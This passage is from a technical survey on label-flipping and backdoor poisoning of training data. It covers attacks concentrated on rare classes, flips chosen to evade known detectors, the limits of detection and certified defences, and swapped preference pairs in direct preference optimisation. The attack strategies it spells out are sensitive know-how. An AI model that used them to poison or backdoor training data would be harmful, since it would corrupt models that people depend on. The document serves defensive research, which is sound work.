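Suppose the test set contains 20 trucks, and the attacker has relabelled a random half of all trucks as cars. About 10 test trucks still have the label "truck". They are a fair sample of all trucks, so the measured recall is still right on average, but it now depends on about 10 examples instead of 20.

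If the attacker has instead relabelled every truck recorded in rain as a car, the examples still labelled as trucks all come from dry weather. The classifier recognises these, so measured recall is 100%, although true recall is about 50%. The classifier also classifies the rainy trucks as cars, which matches their false labels, so the test counts those mistakes as correct.

Flipping test labels from common to rare can make an accurate classifier appear to perform poorly. If a third of the test examples labelled "rare" are really common, a classifier that recognises 90% of rare examples and makes no mistakes on common ones will have a measured recall of 60% on the rare class.

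Test labels can be unreliable even without an attack. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a human review of the 40,000 test pages in a widely used collection of scanned documents. The reviewers found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the pages. To test for flips, a developer therefore needs carefully checked examples that the attacker could not access, with enough from each rare class.

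### Comparing each label with its neighbours

Paudice and colleagues proposed a way to repair the training data directly. It assumes that similar examples usually belong to the same class:

1. For each training example, find the k most similar other examples.
2. Find the most common label among these neighbours and the share of neighbours that have it.
3. If that share is at least a chosen threshold η, give the example that label. Otherwise leave its label alone.
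4. If desired, repeat the process until no more labels change.

They tested the defence against their own greedy attack, with 100 training examples and a threshold of 0.5. They chose k using another 100 examples with trusted labels. When the attacker flipped 20% of the labels, the defence brought the error on tumour measurements and spam back to about its level before the attack. On handwritten digits, the error stayed slightly above that level. Without an attack, the defence increased the error slightly, probably because it relabelled some correct examples.

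Larger values of k worked better when many labels were flipped, and smaller values worked better when few or none were. Paudice and colleagues expected mistaken relabelling to affect both classes about equally. That was reasonable for their datasets, in which the smaller class always made up at least 37% of the examples.

It is not reasonable to expect a recording's label to match most of its neighbours' labels when the recording belongs to a small group. Suppose five correctly labelled trucks have a distinctive sound, and every other nearby recording is a car. Each truck's 10 nearest neighbours include at most four trucks and at least six cars. A majority rule therefore relabels all five trucks as cars, even though nobody has attacked the data.

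In a slightly larger group, the defence can either undo an attack or complete it, depending on how many labels the attacker flips. Suppose there are twelve trucks, and each one's ten nearest neighbours are all among the other eleven. If the attacker relabels four as cars, most of each truck's neighbours still have the correct label, and the defence restores all four. If the attacker relabels eight, most of each truck's neighbours have the false label, and the defence relabels the other four trucks as cars too.

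A smaller k protects smaller groups, but it lets a few false labels outvote the correct ones more easily. A higher threshold also protects these groups, but Paudice and colleagues found that it made the defence less effective against flips.

### Removing the labels with the highest loss

Another approach is to look for examples with high loss, because a false label often conflicts with what the model has learned from the rest of the data. TRIM, one of the defences that Jagielski and colleagues tested, trains a model, removes the examples with the highest loss, and trains again on the rest. It then recomputes the loss for every example, including those it had removed, and repeats the process until the set of removed examples stops changing.

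Removing high-loss examples works poorly when false labels make up a large share of a group. If 98 of 200 unmistakable trucks have their labels flipped at random, a model that estimates the label probabilities perfectly gives every truck a 51% chance of being labelled "truck". The loss is 0.67 for a correctly labelled truck, 0.71 for a mislabelled one, and close to zero for an unmistakable car. A developer who removes the 200 examples with the highest loss therefore removes every truck.

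Once false labels outnumber correct ones, the correct labels have a higher loss. Jagielski and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial dataset of three groups of 20 examples, in which the attacker adds 30 false labels to one group. The model learns the false label for that group, so TRIM removes genuine examples and makes the attack stronger.

They also tested TRIM on the UTKFace photographs, along with SEVER, which removes examples whose gradients are outliers. They trained only the last layer of the network. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each of four heavily damaged groups lost when there were two false labels for every true one.

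| Group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| Second | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| Third | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| Fourth | 24 | 26 | 18 |

A negative number means accuracy rose. On average, TRIM reduced the accuracy loss from 33 points to 12, and SEVER to about 18. But results varied greatly between groups, and the averages probably overstate how well both defences work. Jagielski and colleagues set each defence to remove exactly the right number of examples, which a developer would not know. They also chose the most damaged groups, some of which might have done better after retraining even without a defence.

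TRIM was less effective on film reviews. It reduced the damage by about 8 points when all of BERT was trained, but did not reduce it when only the last layer was trained.

Jagielski and colleagues also tried two detectors designed for backdoors. Activation clustering groups the examples of each class by how the network represents them internally, then looks for a suspicious cluster. Spectral signatures looks for examples unusually far out along the main direction in which the members of a class differ. The table shows the results for the most damaged group in each dataset.

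| Data and detector | Share of poisoned examples found | Share of training data removed | Group's accuracy loss before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22 → 19 points |
| Faces, spectral signatures | 45% | 15% | 22 → 29 points |
| Film reviews, activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 51 → 48 points |
| Film reviews, spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 51 → 52 points |

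Activation clustering found all of the poisoned faces, about 40, but it removed roughly 1,800 images in the process. On the reviews, spectral signatures found slightly less than the 15% of poisoned reviews that random removal would have found.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some attacks have no reliable automatic defence if the learner decides each group's label only from the examples in that group. If the data contain n examples in k groups, an attacker needs to add at most n/k examples. In a simplified case, if a group has 20 examples labelled "truck" and 20 equally convincing ones labelled "car", nothing in the data shows which 20 labels are false. The theorem does not cover defences that use human checking, or learners that use information from other groups.

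### Confident learning

Confident learning is a widely used way to find label errors. It compares each label with the prediction of a model that did not train on that example. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes the procedure, which in its usual form works like this:

1. Split the data into parts. Train a model on all but one part, use it to predict the class probabilities of the examples in that part, and repeat this for every part.
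2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Count an example as a likely error if its probability for some other class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes qualify, use the most probable one.
4. Use these counts to estimate how many labels in each class are wrong, then remove that many examples, starting with those whose recorded label has the lowest probability.

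Using a separate threshold for each class should help rare classes, because models often give them lower probabilities. In the example of 200 unmistakable trucks with 98 random flips, every truck has a truck probability of 0.51, equal to the truck threshold. The car threshold is about 0.995. A truck labelled "car" reaches the truck threshold and is flagged as an error, while one labelled "truck" is not flagged because its car probability is only 0.49. With real data the probabilities would vary, and perhaps only half of the flipped trucks would reach the threshold. This is still better than high-loss filtering, which could hardly separate the flipped trucks from the correctly labelled ones.

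Confident learning fails if the attacker flips the labels of all 98 trucks recorded in rain. Every model trained on part of the data then learns to classify their distinctive sound as "car", so its predictions match the false labels.

Results on accidental label errors vary widely. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewers found 11.8% of the test labels wrong or doubtful, while confident learning with eleven different models estimated that 2% to 6% were wrong. With its default settings, confident learning found less than a quarter of the labels the reviewers had identified. Flagging every page where the model disagreed with the label found 24% to 38% of them, but about half or more of the flags were mistaken.

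Confident learning looks better in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), where on average 85% of its flags were correct over 11 sets of noisy labels. The paper's own method, a label-swap audit of a finished model, reached 94%. The audit took 14 seconds to check 5,000 examples, while the extra training for confident learning took about 23 minutes. These averages do not show how accurate either method is on rare classes, since most flags could be correct even if nearly all the mistaken ones fell on a single rare class.

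### Estimating each example's influence

A developer can look for labels that harm the model rather than labels that look wrong. The direct way is to retrain the model without each example in turn and check whether its performance on trusted data improves. Paudice and colleagues point out that this becomes impractical for large datasets. A dataset of 10,000 examples requires 10,000 rounds of training.

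Influence functions estimate how a training example affects a model without retraining it, but they can be slow and unreliable for deep networks. Jagielski and colleagues used them to design attacks, which involves calculations similar to those used for detection. An attack took 5.4 hours on average when the victim trained only its last layer, and would have taken more than a day when the victim trained the whole network. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* notes that TracIn, another influence estimate, requires copies of the model saved during training.

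Testing examples one at a time can also miss flips that cause a failure together. If all 98 trucks recorded in rain are labelled "car", removing one leaves 97 false labels, and the model still predicts "car" for that sound. Each false label therefore appears harmless. Removing or relabelling the whole group would reveal the harm, but the developer would first have to know which examples belong to it.

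### Why correct rare labels look wrong

All of these methods treat disagreement as a sign of error, but correct rare examples also disagree with their surroundings. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, show this with an artificial dataset of two crescent-shaped classes, one of which makes up 10% of the data. They gave five examples in each class the wrong label. The ten examples that a standard detector ranked as most likely to be mislabeled were all from the rare class, so at least five of them had correct labels.

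The cause was the model's confidence, which tends to be too low on rare classes and too high on common ones. Calibration adjusts a model's probabilities so that, for example, predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. After calibration, the detector flagged examples from both classes. Chibane and colleagues report that calibration also improved detection on 19 real text and tabular datasets. Calibration requires a separate set of labelled examples, and a rare class may have few to spare.

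A similar problem eliminated entire classes of medical images. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods for learning from data with false labels. One of them, Co-teaching, trains two networks at once, and each selects the examples with the lowest loss for the other to learn from. On 7,008 training images of skin lesions with 20% label noise, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes, and the resulting model had zero accuracy on both.

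Some correctly labelled rare images had a higher loss than mislabelled ones, so no single cut-off on the loss could have separated the two groups. Discarding 20% of the images removes about 1,400, which is more than enough to eliminate a whole small class. The noise in this test was artificial and not aimed at the rare classes, so the defence harmed them even without an attack.

A low overall false positive rate can hide this failure. After 98 flips from rare to common, the dataset of 10,000 contains 9,902 correct labels, 102 of them on rare examples. A detector that flags all 102 and no other correct labels has a false positive rate of about 1%. If the developer deletes whatever it flags, no examples labeled rare remain. Developers need to know the false positive rate for each class.

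*CARE* (2026) explains mathematically why a single threshold for all classes rejects too many correctly labeled examples from rare classes. Models are less certain about classes with few examples, and a single threshold cannot distinguish that uncertainty from label noise. Thresholds that vary by class can help, but a class with 20 examples provides little information for setting one.

Detectors that follow an example throughout training have a related weakness. One such detector, area under the margin, averages how far the model's score for the recorded label exceeds its highest score for any other class. According to *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025), mislabelled examples have low margins because training on other examples of the same class pushes the model towards a different answer. A tiny group has few other examples to do this, so the margin of a mislabelled example may look normal.

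A detector that correctly finds rare examples labelled as common may have found honest mistakes rather than an attack. *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) calls this pattern "tail-to-head" noise and gives the example of doctors who mistake a rare disease for a common one. These mistakes have the same effect on a model as an attacker's flips, so they are worth correcting too.

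### Backdoor detectors on imbalanced data

Lin and colleagues measured how imbalance affects backdoor detectors. They tested three on MNIST images with a stamped trigger and a false label. AC is the activation clustering described earlier. ASSET trains a network to give poisoned and clean images different losses. SCALE-UP checks whether a prediction stays the same when the pixel values are multiplied.

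The true positive rate is the share of poisoned images that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images it flags.

| Imbalance ratio | AC, true / false positives | ASSET, true / false positives | SCALE-UP, true / false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.8% / 10.4% | 88.1% / 38.0% | 98.9% / 17.5% |
| 10 | 57.2% / 8.9% | 97.5% / 53.1% | 100.0% / 56.8% |
| 100 | 31.5% / 0.8% | 33.3% / 52.7% | 100.0% / 84.3% |
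| 200 | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.2% |

The three detectors failed in different ways as the ratio rose. AC missed more and more of the poison. At a ratio of 100, SCALE-UP still caught all of it but also flagged 84% of the clean images, making its flags nearly useless, and ASSET was more likely to flag a clean image than a poisoned one. At a ratio of 200, all three flagged almost nothing.

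Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the detectors' reliance on statistics about whole classes or the whole dataset. The common class dominates these statistics, and rare classes have too few examples for reliable estimates. They say SCALE-UP fails because a network biased towards the common class gives stable predictions for many clean images too.

In a comparison of 12 existing detectors on the CIFAR-10 photographs, activation clustering's true positive rate against a simple stamped trigger fell from 97.8% in balanced data to zero at an imbalance ratio of 200. The rate for TED, one of the best detectors in balanced data, fell from 100% to 46.7%.

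Their proposed remedy, RPP, examines each image individually:

1. Train a preliminary network on the suspect data until it has learned any backdoor.
2. Add random noise to an image three times. Each time, record the largest change in the network's probability for any class, then average the three values.
3. Calculate the same score for about 100 images known to be clean.
4. Flag a suspect image if its score is lower than about 95% of the clean scores.

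The method flags images with low scores because a trigger keeps the network's prediction stable when noise changes the rest of the image. Against the same stamped trigger on CIFAR-10, RPP found 98.5% of poisoned images in balanced data and 83.3% at an imbalance ratio of 200. Its false positive rate rose from 5.9% to 14.3%.

In theory, the false positive rate should be at most about 6% with these settings, but it reached 29.6% in one set of CIFAR-10 tests. The theory assumes that the clean reference images and the clean images under inspection come from the same distribution and behave alike. When Lin and colleagues gave the reference set the same class proportions as the training data, the highest rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 12.4%. Part of the remaining excess may arise because the network has trained on the inspected images but not the reference images, which could make its predictions for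 the inspected ones more stable.

RPP was weaker against an attacker who expected it. With a fainter trigger and 10% of the data poisoned, RPP found 99.7% of the poisoned images in balanced data but only 46.5% at an imbalance ratio of 200.

RPP does not address plain label flips, because a relabelled truck contains no trigger to stabilise the prediction. If the network has memorised the truck's false label, noise may well change the prediction, and RPP will then treat the truck as clean. RPP is guaranteed to detect a poisoned image only if the trigger is larger than a calculated minimum, so the guarantee does not cover plain flips. RPP is also unsuited to FLIP, which leaves the training images unchanged.

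### Checking labels with features that never learned them

Dey and Islam tested detectors against FLIP's label-only backdoors in October 2026. They asked whether detectors fail because they use the wrong statistic or because they examine the wrong features (the numbers a network uses to represent an image). Most detectors take their features from a network trained on the suspect labels, and that network has already learned to place mislabelled images near the class the attacker chose for them.

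They kept the labels and the test the same and changed only the features. The test counted how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours had a different label from the image itself. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped image is ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

For an attack meant to make a network classify dogs as cats, the score was 0.546 with features from the poisoned network. It was 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels, and 0.995 with features from a network trained on the correct labels. A real defender would not have the correct labels, but the result shows that training on the false labels had damaged the poisoned network's features.

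The best defence in the main comparison flagged an image as suspicious if its features were closer to another class's average than to its own class's average. To calculate each average, the defence made a first estimate, then recalculated it without the 20% of images farthest from that estimate. Dey and Islam deleted the suspicious images, retrained the network, and compared the outcome with that of SPECTRE, the defence FLIP's creators recommended.

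| Attack and defence | Images deleted, of 50,000 | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

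The class averages removed the truck backdoor completely but only part of the dog backdoor, which still succeeded 24.3% of the time, compared with 6.1% for a network trained on clean labels. High-loss filtering deleted many more correctly labelled images than either defence. To catch 90% of the flips, it had to delete 14,382 correctly labelled images for trucks and 29,393 for dogs, while the class averages deleted 69 and 2,082.

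The method with the better detection score did not always produce a safer model. For dogs, confident learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the class averages, 0.959 against 0.951. But when both methods deleted the same number of images, the backdoor worked 67.3% of the time after confident learning and 25.7% after the class averages. AUROC measures the whole ranking from most to least suspicious, while a developer who deletes 5% of the images uses only the top of that ranking.

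The ranking of the defences also changed when the attacker knew which one the developer would use. The class averages found only 1.4% of the dog flips chosen to evade them, while the neighbour test found 58.5% of the same flips. An attacker could place only 5 flips that evaded the neighbour test, compared with 579 that evaded the class averages.

Dey and Islam also counted how many images of one class could be given another class's label without conflicting with most of their neighbours' labels. No trucks could be relabelled as deer this way, but 265 dogs could be relabelled as cats. These counts match the results for the two attacks, although they tested only one pair with a count of zero, trucks to deer.

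All ten classes in these experiments had 5,000 training images, so the results do not show how the defences treat a rare class. The neighbour test would have the same trouble with small groups as the method of Paudice and colleagues, and because it uses 20 neighbours, larger groups would be affected too. Class averages might cope better. After 98 random flips from truck to car, the truck average would still come from 102 correct labels, and only 1% of the labels behind the car average would be false. But one average may describe a varied class poorly. Dey and Islam caution that DINOv2 learned from web images similar to CIFAR-10, so its features may be less useful for medical scans or other unfamiliar material.

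### Checking class sizes and label files

Counting the labels can reveal some flips. After 98 flips from rare to common, the rare class's recorded count falls from 200 to 102. If the class's true share is steady, chance normally changes its count in a sample of 10,000 by about 14, so a fall of 98 would stand out. Dahme recommends alerts for such changes in the label distribution. An attacker could keep the count constant by also relabelling 98 common examples as rare, but this would double the number of flips. A real change in the data, such as fewer trucks on the road, could also set off the alert.

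Dahme mainly proposes making label files tamper-evident. The developer computes a cryptographic hash of each record, including its label, and combines the hashes in a tree to produce a single code for the whole dataset. The developer then signs this code, and the training program does not run if the data no longer match it. Changing even one label changes the code, so the check works equally well for rare and common classes. It cannot detect false labels that dishonest annotators or users supplied before the developer signed the code.

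## Can training be made to tolerate flipped labels?

Detection leaves some false labels in place, especially when an attacker concentrates them in one small group, so a developer can also choose a training method that tolerates a limited number of flips. Some methods provide a certificate, a proof that changing up to a stated number of training labels would not change a given prediction. Others offer no proof, or help only against random flips. All of these methods work less well for a rare class because it has few correct labels.

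### Averaging over random relabellings

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) presents a defense that adds label noise on purpose. In principle, the developer makes many copies of the training set, flips each label in each copy with a fixed probability q, trains a classifier on every copy, and takes a majority vote. The copies already contain many random flips, so a few more from an attacker hardly change the overall mix of training sets.

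With two classes, let p be the share of classifiers that vote for the winning answer. That answer cannot change as long as the number of flips, r, satisfies

r ≤ ln[1 / (4p(1 − p))] / [2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q) / q)].

The top of the fraction grows as the vote becomes more one-sided. The bottom measures how much a single flip by the attacker changes the mix of noisy copies, and it shrinks towards zero as q approaches 0.5. A larger q therefore makes each flip matter less, but it also makes the vote closer.

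Suppose the prediction for an input is a simple majority among equally similar training examples, all correctly labelled, and q is 0.1.

| Similar training examples | Share of the vote for the right answer | Flips certified by the formula | Flips the majority can really survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 99.997% | 2 | 7 |
| 200 | practically 100% | about 30 | 99 |

The certified number of flips is never more than a prediction can withstand, but it is often fewer. Rosenfeld and colleagues also give a slower calculation that certifies about twice as many flips. Both calculations depend on how many correct labels support a prediction, so neither protects an isolated rare example.

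A useful certificate needs a vote share extremely close to 100%, and training a few thousand classifiers and counting their votes can't establish a share that high. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the repeated training by using a linear classifier whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels, which lets them calculate a guaranteed minimum for p directly. The classifier's features come from another network, which must not have been trained on the suspect labels.

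The experiment used 1,800 training images, half of dogs and half of fish. With no defense, 23 or fewer flips could change more than 99% of the model's test predictions. The smoothed model classified 81.3% of the test images correctly with a certificate that up to 23 flips could not change the prediction. For both figures, the attacker could choose a different set of flips for each test image, so a single set of 23 flips would not necessarily make the undefended model fail on all of them.

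The method did less well with ten classes. On CIFAR-10, it correctly classified and certified half of the test images against 175 flips, or 0.35% of the training labels.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtained larger certificates with a simpler idea. The developer divides the training data into k parts that share no examples, trains one model on each part, and lets the models vote. Each label belongs to only one part, so one flip can change only one vote.

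The certificate is calculated from the gap in votes between the two leading classes. Suppose 250 models vote on a recording, with 170 votes for "truck", 60 for "car" and 20 for "bus". In the worst case, every flip turns one "truck" vote into a "car" vote, which narrows the gap by two. The gap is 110, so 55 flips bring both classes to 115 votes. The certificate is therefore 55 flips if ties go to "truck" and 54 if they go to "car". In general, one vote is subtracted from the gap if the runner-up would win a tie, and the certificate is half the result, rounded down.

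The argument holds only if the rule that assigns examples to parts ignores the labels. Otherwise, a flip could move an example from one part to another and affect two votes. Training must also be repeatable, so that a model whose data have not changed always gives the same answer.

A certificate cannot exceed k/2, its value when all k models agree. Splitting the data into more parts therefore allows larger certificates but leaves each model with less data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) states that such voting methods may need thousands of times more data than a single classifier. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reduces this shortage by using each example to train several models.

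### Why rare classes get weak certificates

Suppose a dataset contains 100 rare examples, and the developer spreads them at random over 250 parts and trains one model on each part. The chance that a given part receives none is (1 − 1/250)¹⁰⁰, or 67%. About 167 of the 250 models are therefore trained without any rare examples and cannot vote for the rare class. Even if the other 83 models recognise a rare input perfectly, they lose the vote.

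The vote then certifies the wrong answer. The gap is 84, so 42 flips could not change the prediction "common". A certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier both gets right and certifies against a stated number of flips.

The next table applies the same arithmetic to the running example, which has 200 rare examples among 10,000. It assumes that a model recognises an unmistakable rare input if its part contains at least one correctly labelled rare example, and that every model recognises common inputs.

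| Parts | Models with no rare example | Certificate for a rare input | Certificate for a common input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 12 flips | 12 flips |
| 50 | 2% | 24 flips | 25 flips |
| 100 | 13% | 36 flips | 50 flips |
| 250 | 45% | 12 flips | 125 flips |
| 500 | 67% | none, because "common" wins | 250 flips |

Increasing the number of parts from 100 to 250 more than doubles the certificate for common inputs but cuts the certificate for rare inputs by two thirds. The rare class's certificate cannot go much above 37 flips with any number of parts, and real models would probably need more than one example to recognise the class. The developer cannot use labels to spread the rare examples evenly across the parts, because the assignment would depend on labels that the attacker may have changed.

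Lin and colleagues tested partition voting on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and nine flipped labels. Certified accuracy fell from 56.2% on balanced data to 26.6% at an imbalance ratio of 10 and 14.8% at a ratio of 200. With a smoothing-based method, it fell from 41.5% to 15.7% over the same range. If the test images were balanced, a model that always gave the same answer would score 10%.

Part of the fall came from the training set shrinking from 50,000 images to about 5,200 as the ratio rose. But the shortage of rare examples must have mattered too. At a ratio of 200, each rare class had 25 images spread across 50 parts, so for any given rare class, about 60% of the models had no examples to train on.

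Median certified robustness, the most common summary, is the number of flips against which a classifier certifies half of the test inputs. It can hide failures in rare classes, because if a class makes up 2% of the test set, losing all its certificates hardly moves the median. Levine and Feizi do not break their main results down by class.

The limit also applies to defences other than voting. Wang and colleagues show that, if the Lethal Dose Conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence. For a rare class, even the best defence may tolerate only a few flips.

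### Learning from unlabelled data first

An attacker who can only flip labels leaves the images intact, so Levine and Feizi first train a network on all the images without labels to learn which features distinguish them. Each of the k models then only has to learn how those features relate to the labels in its own part of the data. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10.

| Parts | Images per part | Accuracy and median certificate without this step | Accuracy and median certificate with it |
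|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 70.2%, 9 changes | 90.9%, 25 flips |
| 250 | 200 | 55.7%, 5 changes | 90.3%, 124 flips |
| 1,000 | 50 | 44.5%, none | 89.0%, 392 flips |

(The certificates without this step cover added and removed images, so they count changes of that kind.)

On a dataset of 39,209 German traffic signs in 43 classes, the median certificate with 400 parts was 176 flips, or 0.4% of the dataset but about 19% of an average class. The certificate of 392 flips on CIFAR-10 is about 8% of a class.

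Good features should let a model recognise trucks after seeing one or two labelled examples, which makes the assumption behind the running example's table more realistic. They do not help a model trained on a part with no trucks.

Levine and Feizi found a way around this problem for two classes, handwritten 1s and 7s. They grouped the images into two clusters without using the labels, then gave each of 13,007 models a single label. One label is enough to name both clusters, because if an image in the first cluster is labeled 1, the model treats the second cluster as 7s. The method correctly classified 95.5% of the test images with a guarantee that flipping up to 5,952 labels, or 45.8% of them, would not change those predictions.

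In principle, the same trick could protect a rare class. If trucks and cars formed two clean clusters, the 9,800 car labels would be enough to identify the car cluster, and the other would have to be trucks. The attacker would then need about 5,000 flips instead of 100. But a clustering algorithm might well split such lopsided data into two groups of cars, one of which includes the trucks. With many classes, identifying one cluster also gives much less information about the others.

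### Exact certificates

Partition voting assumes that one flip is enough to change a model's vote. If changing the vote takes 20 flips, the certificate understates how safe the prediction is. An exact certificate gives the true number of flips required.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) calculates exact certificates for very wide neural networks, which behave like support vector machines, but the calculation is practical for only a few hundred training examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) makes the calculation fast enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

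Their shortcut uses strong regularisation, which keeps the network from fitting any one label too closely. Every training example then has equal weight. With two classes, the network adds up the test input's similarity to each training example, counting one class as positive and the other as negative, and the sign of the total decides the answer. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so the attacker does best to flip the labels that contribute most to the current answer, one after another, until the total changes sign.

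Suppose a new truck has a similarity of 1 to each of the 200 training trucks and 0.01 to each of the 9,800 cars. The total is 200 − 98 = 102 in favour of "truck". Each flipped truck label lowers the total by 2, so 51 flips bring it to zero. For a new car with a similarity of 1 to each car and 0.01 to each truck, it would take 4,899 flipped car labels. If the truck's similarity to each car were 0.03 instead of 0.01, the network would classify it as a car even with clean labels, because the cars would contribute 294 and the trucks only 200.

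Mohgaonkar and colleagues also improved partition voting. They calculate how many flips each model needs before it switches to each other class, then find the combination of switches that changes the vote with the fewest flips. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 219 flips with ten models and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it was 356 flips with 12 models and 82 with 1,200. A single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 certified some images against as many as 1,000 flips.

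Needing fewer parts should help rare classes. If the developer divides 200 trucks among ten parts, each part gets about 20, and every part almost certainly gets some. But Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested only datasets with classes of similar size, and their main results are again medians over all classes. The certificates are also exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a real network whose narrowest layer has w units, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to ln(w) / √w.

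### A limit on automatic defences

Better certificates cannot get round the theorem of Jagielski and colleagues about attacks on small groups, which rests on three assumptions:

- The data consist of k groups that do not overlap, and the learner knows which group each example belongs to.
- There are two classes, and the learner gives every member of a group the same answer.
- The learner chooses that answer using only the labels inside the group, and picks the one that makes the fewest errors on them.

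The attacker copies every example in the smallest of the k groups, which has at most n/k of the n examples, and adds the copies with the opposite label. The learner can then do no better than guess at random in that group. If the attacker adds one more false label, the false labels there outnumber the true ones.

When groups differ in size, the attack can require far fewer added examples. If the smallest group makes up a share α of the population, fewer than 2αn added examples are enough with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−αn/2). Jagielski and colleagues give the example of n = 1,000 training examples in five groups, the smallest with a 1% share. Under the first bound, the attack could need up to 200 added examples, but under the second, 20 are enough with a probability above 99%.

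An attacker who can relabel existing examples needs only half as many flips as the class has examples, or 49 flips for the 98 trucks recorded in rain. No certificate for such a learner can exceed this limit, however the developer trains it.

The theorem covers nearest-neighbour classifiers and some linear models. Neural networks may only partly meet its assumptions. The theorem does not apply to the method for handwritten 1s and 7s, because that method also uses labels from outside the group.

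### Corrected and bounded losses

If the flips are random within each class and the developer knows how common they are, changing the loss can undo their average effect. Natarajan and colleagues proposed such a correction in 2013. As in the threshold formula, a and b are the fractions of rare and common examples that the attacker relabels. Write L(rare) for the ordinary loss of a prediction when the correct answer is "rare", and L(common) when it is "common". An example with the recorded label "rare" then has the corrected loss

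[(1 − b) × L(rare) − a × L(common)] / (1 − a − b).

For a recorded label of "common", the formula is the same except that the two classes are swapped, as are a and b. After 98 flips from rare to common, a is 0.49 and b is 0. Examples labelled "common" keep their ordinary loss, while each of the 102 remaining rare examples gets a loss of 1.96 × L(rare) − 0.96 × L(common). The 1.96 weight makes the 102 examples count as much as the original 200, and the negative term cancels the effect of the 98 false "common" labels.

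The correction has several weaknesses with a rare class:

- **Estimating a.** The developer needs rare examples whose true class is certain. With 20 of them, the estimate of a could easily fall anywhere between about 0.27 and 0.71.
- **Negative terms.** With the usual cross-entropy loss, a network that memorises the remaining rare examples can make the corrected loss fall without limit.
- **Concentrated flips.** If the attacker relabels exactly the trucks recorded in rain, every one of them has the label "car" and keeps its ordinary loss. The correction does nothing for them.

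Training with a bounded loss doesn't require knowing the flip rates. Under cross-entropy, an example's loss grows without limit as the network becomes more certain that the label is wrong. Absolute error, which is one minus the probability the network gives the recorded label, never exceeds 1. If that probability is 1%, absolute error pushes the network towards the label about one-hundredth as strongly as cross-entropy does.

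Training with absolute error gives little weight to examples whose labels the network assigns a low probability, which helps when the label is false. But the network may also assign a low probability to a correct label on an unusual truck. The truck then has little effect on training, for the same reason that high-loss filtering discards it.

Class weights can defeat both methods. A weight of 33 on every recorded rare label raises the maximum absolute error from 1 to 33, so a false rare label regains much of its influence. With the corrected loss, class weights can adjust for the flipped labels a second time. After 98 flips from rare to common, the weight calculated from the recorded class sizes is 97 for each remaining rare example. But the correction already makes up for the missing rare labels, so the right weight is 49, based on the true class sizes. Combining the correction with a weight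 of 97 gives the rare class about twice the intended influence.

### Robust training on preferences

Yang and colleagues designed a defence for direct preference optimisation based on how much swapping each pair of answers would change the gradient. Their first method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs whose swaps would change it most, where K is the largest number of swaps the developer expects. It does not try to identify which pairs the attacker swapped.

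The second method, Soft-Trim-K, keeps all the pairs but gives less weight to the same K pairs. In the main experiment, the weights ranged from about 0.09 for the most influential pair to almost 1 for the least influential of the K.

The researchers proved a limit on how far either method can move training away from ordinary training on clean data. The limit has two parts: the harm from discarding correct pairs and the effect of swapped pairs that remain. For Trim-K, the second part is at most K × δ / (N − K), where N is the number of pairs and δ is the largest effect that swapping any remaining pair could have.

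In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues swapped 30% of 160,000 pairs and measured how far the trained model's choices among 100 candidate answers differed from those of a model trained on clean data. A score of zero means the two models agree completely. When the attacker swapped the most influential pairs, the score was 0.155 without a defence, 0.064 with Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 with Trim-K. This attack is the best case for Trim-K, which removes exactly the pairs that the attacker swapped.

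The advantage was much smaller when the attacker chose pairs to move the model towards a particular target. Yang and colleagues then combined trimming with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Trim-K with the penalty scored 0.118, and the penalty alone scored 0.130.

These results give little assurance that rare subjects are protected. Suppose 200 of the 160,000 pairs concern a rarely discussed medicine, and the attacker swaps 100 of them. The limit on the remaining effect is tiny because it is an average over all pairs, yet half of the advice about the medicine is now reversed. If the 200 pairs are unusually influential, Trim-K might remove them all, including the correct ones. Across three datasets, the versions with a penalty did better than ordinary training when the attacker swapped 20% to 30% of the pairs. At lower rates, the defence could do more harm than the attack.

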